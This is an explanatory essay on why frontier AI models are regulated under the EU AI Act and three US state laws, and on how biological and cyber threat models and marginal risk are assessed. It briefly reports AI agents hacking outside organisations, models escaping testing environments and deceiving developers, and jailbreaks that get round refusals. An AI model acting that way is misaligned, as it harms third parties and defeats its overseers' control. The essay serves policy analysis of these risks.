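# Why frontier AI systems are singled out for regulation, and whether biosecurity and cybersecurity risks justify the obligations

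## What is a frontier AI system, and what must its developers do?

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, together with the software people use to access it. The European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois impose additional duties on the developers of these models. The usual reason is that a highly capable model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. The legislative findings in *California SB 53* (2025) list both dangers, along with loss of control over the systems.

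### Models, compute and weights

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can use for many purposes, from writing software to analysing scientific papers. EU law calls these models general-purpose AI models. Older AI products mostly do one job each, such as filtering spam. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, stresses that foundation models take large amounts of data and computing to produce (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

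The model itself is a very long list of numbers, its weights, which determine how an input turns into an output. Training sets those numbers. The developer's computers run text or other data through the model, measure how far its output falls from the right one, and adjust the weights slightly to shrink the error, over and over. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For the usual kind of language model there is a rule of thumb:

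C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of weights in use at each step, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with one trillion active weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the threshold the three US states have set.

Answering one question with the finished model takes a tiny fraction of that effort. Anyone with a copy of the weights therefore has most of what the developer paid for, which is why regulations repeatedly address the security of the weights.

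Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers build some of them into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others, such as checks on who is opening an account and filters that scan questions and answers, run on the developer's computers. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without those checks and filters, and can retrain it until it stops refusing. Users of an open-weight model can do the same, because anyone can download, run and modify its weights.

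Red-teaming is structured testing in which people deliberately look for harmful abilities or flaws. Developers and outside testers use it to learn what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold.

### Where the frontier lies

"Frontier" is a relative term. Bommasani and colleagues included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 among their examples from March 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study for the World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by capability rather than a fixed amount of compute. Under this definition, the boundary shifts with technical progress and with the tools and permissions people give a model, so connecting the same weights to other software may change whether they count as frontier AI.

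That definition keeps up with the technology, but a company can't easily tell from it whether a law will apply to a model it hasn't trained yet. Legislators have preferred a numerical threshold. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Because a fixed threshold can become outdated as the technology advances, the act also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and may then need separate legislation.

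### Kinds of obligation

Governments can ask a good deal or very little of a frontier developer. Roughly from lightest to heaviest, the options are these:

1. Report to government. The developer tells an authority that it has a covered model, or who owns the company and whom to contact. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, relied largely on reporting.
2. Publish a safety framework. This is a document in which the developer sets out which dangerous abilities it looks for, at what level it will act, and how. The developer writes its own rules, but the three states also require it to follow them, which turns a voluntary promise into an enforceable one.
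3. Test for dangerous abilities, by red-teaming or other evaluations, before release or at intervals.
4. Protect the weights against theft and tampering.
5. Report incidents to an authority within a deadline.
6. Submit to audit. An outsider with access to internal documents checks whether the developer did what it was supposed to do.
7. Restrict access. The developer withholds a model, or some of its abilities, from some or all users.
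8. Obtain approval before release, as a drug company must for a new medicine.

The order is only approximate. Protecting weights from a foreign intelligence service could cost a company far more than a yearly audit. None of the four laws described below requires a regulator to approve a model before release, and the June 2026 US executive order set up a voluntary government review.

### The main laws in December 2026

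The EU's AI Act divides general-purpose AI models into two tiers. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that a model generally falls in the lower tier if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video. If its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or it meets other criteria in the act, it may fall in the upper tier, for models with systemic risk. According to EUbusiness, its provider must then notify the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, without delay. Article 55 of the act also requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to secure the model and the hardware it runs on.

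The three state laws share most of their text. California's came first. New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) dates to 6 July 2026.

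All three laws use the 10²⁶ threshold and then divide developers by size. Any frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only a "large frontier developer", with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models. Only large developers face civil penalties for breaking these rules, including the reporting rules that apply to every frontier developer.

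None of the three requires a specific dangerous-capability test or security standard for the weights. The framework must describe how the developer approaches both, and the state can then hold the developer to that description.

Illinois went further on verification. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks compliance with the act's framework and transparency rules, so a developer with a weak framework could follow it faithfully and pass. Auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins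 Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack safety expertise, and that safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

The maximum fines for the EU are those in Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary.

| | EU AI Act (systemic risk) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
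|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Providers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP or meeting other criteria | Developers of foundation models above 10²⁶ FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Same lines as California, for models with a link to New York; academic research at the state's accredited universities exempt | Same lines as California |
| Main duties | Notify AI Office; evaluate model; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure model | Safety framework; transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | Safety framework; transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years | Safety framework; transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours; yearly disclosure statement; yearly independent audit; whistleblower protection |
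| Dates | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
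| Source | CADE, EUbusiness, Wilson Sonsini | State of California, Latham & Watkins | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly, Latham & Watkins |

The EU law therefore covers models trained with less compute. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP can fall under its systemic-risk rules but under none of the state laws. The EU's maximum fines are also much larger. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to 3% of it, or €300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold.

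Many governments have nothing comparable. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a British approach that governs AI at the point of use through existing regulators, with no separate law on frontier development at the time of writing. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

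### Enforcement and federal pre-emption

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are four months old. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. The Commission says it plans to talk first and use formal powers when talks fall short, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler.

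In the autumn, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement) that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the act covers models that escape a testing environment. The doubt probably arises because the act's duties fall on providers who place models on the market, and a model in internal testing may not yet be on the market. The state laws do cover internal use, but their incident rules count loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, unless the event meets another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

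*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed since. It also relays an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding EU duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the letter, had earlier judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* These critics campaign for stricter enforcement, but the state laws clearly rely on companies' own accounts too, at least until the Illinois audits begin.

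In the United States, the state laws face a different uncertainty, which is that federal law may override, or pre-empt, them. President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation in December 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later, as the National Law Review noted. Such an order does not by itself repeal a state statute. In July 2026, Illinois governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president had so far been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. All three states also let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, once the state has designated one. Illinois would accept only a federal standard that included independent audits.

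These laws are well founded only if the most capable models belong in a legal class of their own, and if the biological and cyber risks that lawmakers cite justify the duties attached to that class. To justify those duties, the risks must be serious enough, and these models must add enough to them.

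## Why single out frontier models instead of regulating AI in general?

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes an early and detailed case for regulating frontier models separately. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper argues that rules for particular sectors, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure, are valuable but would miss some of the gravest risks, because criminals and hostile governments don't belong to a regulated sector. It proposes safety standards, reporting to government and some means of enforcement, with duties that begin while a company is still developing its model. It reserves licences for cases where the evidence points to large-scale harm and milder rules look inadequate.

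"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Including danger in the definition makes it awkward to ask whether frontier models are dangerous. Some of its authors preferred to define the frontier by new and broad capabilities alone, which makes the argument easier to test.

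### The argument, premise by premise

The 2023 paper names three problems: unexpected abilities, misuse and rapid spread. The case for regulating developers also needs some premises about who builds these models and what they stand to lose. In full, it runs like this:

1. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, and its developer may miss them.
2. Once a model is in wide use, misuse is hard to prevent.
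3. A model's abilities spread quickly to other people.
4. New abilities usually appear first in the largest general-purpose models.
5. Few companies can build those models.
6. Developers can take precautions that users cannot.
7. Developers would not bear the full cost of a disaster, so they will tend to take too few precautions.

If all of this is true, governments have a reason to place duties on the developers of frontier models before any harm occurs.

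One reason to single out frontier models is that they may gain abilities nobody predicted. As developers add computing power and data, a language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly, but its score on a particular task can stay near zero and then jump. Anderljung and colleagues (2023) give arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples. Sceptics reply that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a task counts as solved only if ten digits in a row are right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 99%, its chance of solving the task goes from 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, to 11% and then to 90%. Anderljung and colleagues answer that the all-or-nothing result is often the one that matters, and that nobody knows in advance which smoother measure would predict it.

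Later evidence supports a version of the premise that doesn't depend on jumps, because a finished model can gain abilities. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which did better on many tasks when it had more time to work on an answer, even though its weights stayed the same. People can also connect a model to new software. A May 2026 commentary (Fortune, 2026) raises the question of how anyone could predict what a model will do with a tool that didn't exist when it passed its tests. The AI agents that hacked outside organisations, which the EU was investigating in autumn 2026, may be a more direct example, if their developers didn't foresee the hacking. This evidence suggests that surprises are likely and that a single test before release is a weak safeguard, but it doesn't show that the next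 surprise will be dangerous.

People trying to misuse a model look for wording, known as a jailbreak, that gets round its trained refusals. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. By mid-2026 the safeguards on some leading models held up under tests that easily broke others, so a developer's effort evidently makes a difference. A deeper difficulty is that the same answer may help both a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack, so stricter refusals will also get in the way of legitimate work.

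The abilities of frontier models can spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Competitors can also reproduce an ability independently. DeepMind had a model that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it. Anderljung and colleagues caution that their examples may not be typical, but OpenAI's o1 fits the same pattern. By July 2025 almost every other frontier company, including Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, had replicated o1's approach, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. DeepSeek also published the weights of its version, and nobody can take back the copies people have already downloaded.

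The premise that new abilities appear first in the largest models has held up less well. Scale has reliably improved performance on many tasks, which is why the 2023 paper suggested 10²⁶ FLOP as one possible marker of danger. But alongside o1, OpenAI released o1-mini, a far smaller model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both. Size is therefore a rough guide at best. Still, all of these models came from a leading developer, so it is probably true that new general abilities tend to appear first at the companies that build the largest models, even when the models that have them are small. This doesn't apply to specialised systems, such as those that predict the toxicity of chemical compounds. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left these out and recommended more targeted rules for them.

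Few companies can afford to build frontier models, so a regulator can keep track of them. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create. Two years later, Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions, and the number of US companies building them at five to ten. That number could grow, and a 2023 paper accepts that if millions of people could build such models, it might be better to regulate their use and prepare defences against them.

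A developer can choose the training data, test the model during training, train it to refuse harmful requests, delay its release and guard the weights. A shop or hospital that rents access to the model can take none of these precautions, and usually can't even detect a dangerous property the model acquired in training. The developer's advantage is greatest before release. If it chooses to publish the weights, it gives up most of its later control.

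A developer may have too little financial incentive to prevent a disaster, because it can't lose more than its assets. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling a disaster that costs society $1 trillion. The expected loss to society is $1 billion. If the developer has assets of $50 billion, a court can collect no more than that, so the developer's own expected loss is at most $50 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $200 million would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the developer at least four times its own expected loss. The developer's reputation and its staff's consciences are also reasons to prevent harm. But its expected liability may be even lower than $50 million. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that the law is generally reluctant to hold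 makers of general-purpose technology liable for harm they could not foresee. Telephone makers, for example, aren't liable for crimes that people plan over the phone.

### Which premises apply only to frontier models?

Taken one at a time, the three problems Anderljung and colleagues describe don't fully support their claim that frontier models are fundamentally different from other software and from most other AI.

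| Premise | Ordinary software | Narrow AI, such as a hiring tool | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected dangerous abilities | Flaws are common, new abilities rare | Mostly confined to one task | Possible in many fields at once |
| Misuse is hard to prevent | Yes | Yes, within one task | Yes, across many tasks |
| Abilities spread quickly | Yes, because copying is cheap | Yes, if the code or data gets out | Yes, though running a copy can require expensive hardware |
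| New abilities appear first in the largest general models | No | No | Often |
| Few companies can build it | Only for some products | No | Yes |
| Developers can do what users cannot | Often, for example by fixing flaws | Partly, because buyers can test it too | Yes, above all before release |
| Developers escape part of the cost | Yes | Yes, but the harm is usually smaller | Yes, and the harm could be far larger |

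Ordinary software can also be misused, copied, or cause damage that its makers don't pay for. An operating system is fairly similar to a frontier model in that few companies make one, millions of people depend on it, and most users can't repair it. But it doesn't acquire skills in chemistry or hacking that its makers never designed. Frontier models differ because their abilities are both broad and uncertain, and because only a small number of companies can examine a model before anyone else has it.

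That also separates them from older general-purpose models. After a few years of wide use, people know much better what a model can do, and many may have a copy or an equivalent. The model can still be dangerous, but new duties on its developer would come too late to achieve much.

### Should the law regulate uses instead?

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online education company Coursera, thinks it is a basic mistake to write laws that target models. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, which he submitted to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, compares AI to the electric motor. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could run a dangerous medical device or a machine in a weapons laboratory. Governments regulate medical devices and weapons, but not motors. In a 2024 TIME article, Ng applied the same reasoning to SB 1047, a California bill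 on frontier models that the governor later vetoed. He argued that motor manufacturers can't guarantee that nobody will use their motors in a bomb, so making them liable would put them in an impossible position.

Wang and colleagues strengthen this objection. Hiring, lending and tenant-screening tools all help to make decisions about people, so a single set of rules on fairness and explanation suits them. A general-purpose model may write both children's stories and legal documents, and the risks of the two have little in common. All its uses share only technical features, such as the amount of computing used in training, which indicate little about any particular harm. Technical rules also encourage evasion. When the EU restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. The resulting crops had similar commercial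 traits, fell outside the rule and may have been no safer.

Britain's policy of governing AI at the point of use rested on a similar view. A 2022 policy paper restated that approach, but the arrival of ChatGPT a few months later strengthened doubts about whether it was enough, according to Ritchie and colleagues. The government set up an AI Safety Institute to monitor the risks, and Labour, which took power in 2024, promised legislation on frontier AI development.

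Regulating use works when somebody is there to obey the rule. Compare two cases.

Suppose a retailer buys software that ranks job applicants and has learned from past hiring decisions to favour men. If 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply, and the software shortlists 300 men and 180 women, a woman's chance of being shortlisted is 60% of a man's. The developer knows what the tool is for, so it can test for this bias on past applications before selling it. The retailer can compare the shortlisting rates for men and women after a month and switch the tool off if it finds such a gap. A regulator knows whom to investigate. Rejected applicants can get a second review or compensation, although neither will give back the months they spent without work.

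A general model could help someone make a biological weapon. That person would not comply with a rule requiring users to complete an impact assessment, and making the weapon is already a crime, so a further ban on this use of AI would add little. The developer, however, can test for the ability before release, train the model to refuse, and watch for suspicious accounts if it runs the model on its own computers. Suppliers of laboratory materials may be able to stop the attempt later. But the developer cannot recall the model's weights once it has published them, and nothing done after an outbreak can reverse the deaths.

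| | Discriminatory hiring tool | General model that could help a weapon maker |
|---|---|---|
| Who can prevent the harm? | Developer, employer and regulator | Developer first, then perhaps suppliers and police |
| When? | Before sale and throughout use | Mostly before release or while the developer controls access |
| Can anyone undo it? | In part, through new decisions and compensation | No, once people have died |

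The motor analogy fits hosted models poorly, because a company that hosts a model can see customers' requests and close their accounts, whereas a motor's maker never learns what its customers do with it. The analogy fits open-weight models better, since their developers can't see what users do with them. Even these models differ from motors, though, because they can have capabilities their developers never noticed.

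Rules on how AI is used can also be burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan examined HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects people's access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill defined a "decision" so broadly that a small firm advertising a job on social media might have needed both a plan and an assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. A rule that applies to ten developers could easily cost the economy less than one that applies to every employer.

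Legislators also cannot list every use of AI in advance. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that trying to do so was like a losing game of whac-a-mole, and that some risks come "irreducibly" from the model, according to openparliament.ca.

Wang and colleagues allow exceptions to their rule. They would accept regulating the technology if rules on use are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of regulating outweigh the damage. They discuss AI-assisted biological weapons as a possible exception. The hiring tool doesn't meet the first condition, because ordinary discrimination law can be applied to the employer. This is true even if the employer uses a frontier model to rank applicants, so duties on developers don't replace the rules on hiring.

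### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise the deeper difficulty that a model often can't see what makes a request harmful. A phishing email may only ask the reader to open a link before a deadline. It is malicious because of the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To be sure of refusing phishing emails, the model would have to refuse to write any emails. They make the same argument about biology, where most of what a would-be attacker needs to ask concerns ordinary laboratory work. If the model can't tell a good request from a bad one, neither improving the model nor testing it more strictly will solve the problem. They want most defences, such as email scanners, placed where attacks happen, and say that safety researchers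 should measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of the tools people already have.

They do allow exceptions. For instance, a model should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material in any setting. They also think red-teaming is useful as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lead author on the 2023 paper, replied that precautions sometimes make sense at the level of the model and sometimes elsewhere, and that blanket statements are unhelpful. That seems the better position. Whether a request is harmful depends on context, but anyone who obtains the weights also obtains the model's ability to fulfil it. Email scanners have a reasonable chance of stopping phishing because each message arrives on a system the defender controls. Whether weapons can be stopped in a similar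 way depends on the particular defences against them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want any company that hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of misuse, but that there is no legal way to make them do so. So they agree with much of the argument about incentives, and disagree mainly about what tests and refusals can achieve.

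Ball and Ramakrishnan accept most of the point about context but conclude that regulation should target the company. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A drug maker's actions don't usually make a drug riskier after it leaves the factory, but a bank's mismanagement can make its product dangerous overnight. An AI developer might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or combine two models that are harmless separately. No test of a single model would reveal any of these problems. Purely as an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on relevant research and development. The three state laws partly adopt this company-based approach by using a revenue threshold.

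### Does the word "frontier" favour large companies?

*The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024) urges readers to reject the term "frontier AI" altogether. The term may be objectionable because it evokes the American frontier, an idea that people used to justify seizing and exploiting land (Schneier on Security, *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, 2024). It also flatters companies that want few restrictions by making them sound like explorers.

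Companies have also adopted the word "frontier", including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* notes, and so has the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The British government then focused its 2023 AI Safety Summit on the risks of frontier AI. *Frontier AI*, Nerlich's (2023) history of the term, quotes the summit participant Jack Stilgoe, who complained that the government had missed an opportunity to lead on regulation. Ng suspects that large companies that would rather not compete with free, open-source software exaggerate the dangers so that licences and reporting rules will "pull up the ladder" behind them. Such rules would shield established companies from competition if no one else could afford to comply.

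The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* observes that definitions and metaphors can affect policy agendas and how well laws work. But the argument for treating frontier models separately doesn't depend on the word "frontier". It would be the same if we called them "the most capable general-purpose models", and a company's interest in its conclusion doesn't make it false. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* defends "frontier AI" as a useful label for the most advanced models at a given time, but warns that governance shouldn't be limited to them.

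The worry about competition is more serious, and Anderljung and colleagues share it. They list industry capture of the regulator, concentration of power in licensed companies and abuse by governments among the ways their own proposal could go wrong. How serious the worry is depends on the duty. Because the state laws have a revenue threshold, a start-up doesn't have to pay for a yearly audit in Illinois. Requiring every developer to get a licence before training a large model would do much more to keep out new competitors. Open-weight developers are a harder case because, whatever their size, they may be unable to follow rules that depend on control over users.

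### Does it distract from harms that are already happening?

People already lose jobs and loans to biased software, and fraudsters already clone voices to impersonate real people. AlgoSoc (2023) saw the 2023 summit as a wrong turn that looked increasingly like "safety washing", in which talk of safety gives companies a respectable image. Ng argues that Congress and the White House have limited time for AI, and that hypothetical catastrophes take some of it away from risky products. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) argues that risk categories tend to reflect the interests of dominant groups and leave out marginalised people. It adds that some AI technologies involve uncertainty too deep for anyone to calculate a probability, so calling it "risk" is falsely precise.

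This last point applies fully to biological catastrophe, and anyone who cites such a catastrophe to justify a law should take the point seriously. The competition for attention is also real, but a legislature can pass more than one rule. The EU's AI Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, treats AI in employment as high-risk, and sets separate duties for general-purpose models. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), a consumer group, similarly recommends different rules for different automated systems, matched to accurately described harms. Anderljung and colleagues also call for urgent action on the risks of existing AI.

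Britain's experience gives some reason to doubt that ignoring frontier models would have led to stricter regulation of AI. According to Ritchie and colleagues, a House of Lords committee judged in 2018 that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. Policy concentrated on issues such as bias for the next four years, yet regulation stayed light. One country is weak evidence, but something other than a preoccupation with catastrophe evidently kept regulation light there.

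A government can also look ahead without believing every forecast. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends thinking about future AI as long as it is humble about what we know and keeps to futures we can reasonably understand from today's technology and society. A weapon maker asking a chatbot for help is well within that limit, though that doesn't establish how much the chatbot would help.

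### What follows before anyone has measured a risk

The argument gives governments a reason to treat frontier developers differently when the harm would be severe and irreversible, the user would ignore any rule, and the developer could do something useful beforehand. Governments can use it to decide whom to regulate and roughly when, but it can't show that any existing model makes an attack more likely. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues themselves thought that no deployed model yet appeared to have abilities as dangerous as those they feared.

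Whether the argument justifies a duty therefore depends on how burdensome the duty is. Asking ten large companies to report what they have tested and what went wrong imposes little burden, and uncertainty is a good reason to ask. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider reducing that uncertainty arguably the main task of frontier regulation for now. Keeping a useful model from the public, or requiring a licence to build one, imposes a much greater burden and needs evidence of a specific danger. Wang and colleagues' conditions support the same conclusion. Rules on use alone look impractical against someone making a weapon, but whether AI-assisted attacks are plausible and whether regulation would do more good than harm are questions of fact.

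## What exactly is the risk a rule is meant to reduce?

"AI risk" can refer to a biased hiring tool, a cloned voice, a terrorist using a chatbot or a model that escapes its developer's control. No single duty would reduce all of these. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Estimating either one requires specifying the harm, its cause and how the cause would lead to the harm.

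Even "cyber risk" is too broad. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) criticize researchers for often lumping together different threats, such as writing malicious software and finding flaws in other people's software. A filter that blocks requests for malicious software would do little to stop attackers from searching for flaws, because an attacker may ask a model to check a program in the same words as its owner.

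### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a specific account of who would cause harm, by what steps, with what help from AI, and with what result. The idea comes from computer security. It has five parts:

1. The actor, including their skills, money and access to the model.
2. The actor's intent.
3. The step at which AI helps.
4. The obstacles that remain even with that help.
5. The harm if the attempt succeeds.

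Suppose someone with a biology degree but little laboratory experience wants to start an outbreak. They use a chatbot, which runs on the developer's computers, to understand the scientific literature. They still have to obtain materials, do skilled laboratory work and avoid attention. If they succeed, thousands of people could die. The developer might reduce this risk by training the chatbot to refuse such requests and by monitoring accounts. If one detail of the scenario changed, a different duty could be more useful.

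| Change to the story | More useful | Less useful |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign intelligence service steals the weights | Security for the weights | Filters and account checks on the developer's computers |
| The developer has published the weights | Testing before publication | Monitoring of accounts |
| Nobody intends harm, but an AI agent breaks into a system while doing its assigned task | Limits on what the agent can reach; monitoring inside the company | Checks on who the customer is |
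| Buying materials is the hardest remaining step | Checks by suppliers | Stricter refusals |
| The harm is thousands of small thefts | Incident reports, which show what is going wrong | A single test before release |

Remaining obstacles matter because an attacker has to get past all of them. Suppose an attack has four steps, with chances of success of 50%, 50%, 50% and 8%. If the steps are independent, the whole attack has a 1% chance of success (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.08). A model that raises one of the 50% chances to 70% raises the total to 1.4%. Supplier checks that halved the 8% chance would more than cancel that increase, bringing the total down to 0.7%. Without those checks, even a model that made one of the 50% steps certain would only raise the total to 2%. A test of that step alone would show a gain of 50 percentage points, while the gain for the whole attack would be one point. Real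 steps are rarely independent, since a competent attacker tends to be good at several of them, but the remaining obstacles still matter.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (June 2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung found that AI companies' own threat modelling mostly focused on whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and less on how likely that was. They warn that this can make a company's limits too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may improve its defences.

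### Measuring what a model adds

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on model safety called for researchers to measure marginal risk. A month earlier, Kapoor and colleagues had published a six-step method for doing so. They designed it for open-weight models, so they compare the risk with what closed models and older tools such as web search already allow. The same steps work for any model once the comparison changes. They illustrate it with software that automatically finds security flaws:

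1. Identify the threat. Hackers working alone, small groups or governments might use a model to search code for flaws.
2. Describe the existing risk. Attackers already had automated tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it fail. They also had a built-in advantage, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw and a defender has to worry about all of them.
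3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools, arrange their protections in layers, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models. They also doubted that closed models would reliably prevent it, since looking for flaws is often legitimate.
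5. Consider how easily defenders could respond. Researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer, and Google was using them to explain what malicious files do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

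They concluded that the marginal risk was low. That conclusion covered only one kind of cyber threat in early 2024, and better models could easily make the last assumption false.

Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to grade seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. In the biosecurity study, Gopal and colleagues identified a clear threat, that untrained people could obtain and create pathogens able to cause a pandemic. But they didn't examine how such a person would fare without a model, compare the model's help with what was already on the internet, or mention controls on buying raw materials. In the cybersecurity study, Seger and colleagues described malicious software in very broad terms, without identifying clear attackers or showing that open models had contributed to any incident.

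Kapoor and colleagues therefore judged that research at the time couldn't establish the marginal risk in either field, though they added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily a flawed one. But when they applied the same method to fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk, because open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and had already caused clear harm.

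They acknowledge that the method has limits. It doesn't weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, so it isn't enough on its own to determine whether a developer should release one. It also can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### Does the baseline drift upward?

If analysts compare each new model with the tools that already exist, each model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 1% without AI, and each new model multiplies it by 1.1. After ten models the chance is 2.6%, even though every developer could truthfully report that its own model added very little marginal risk.

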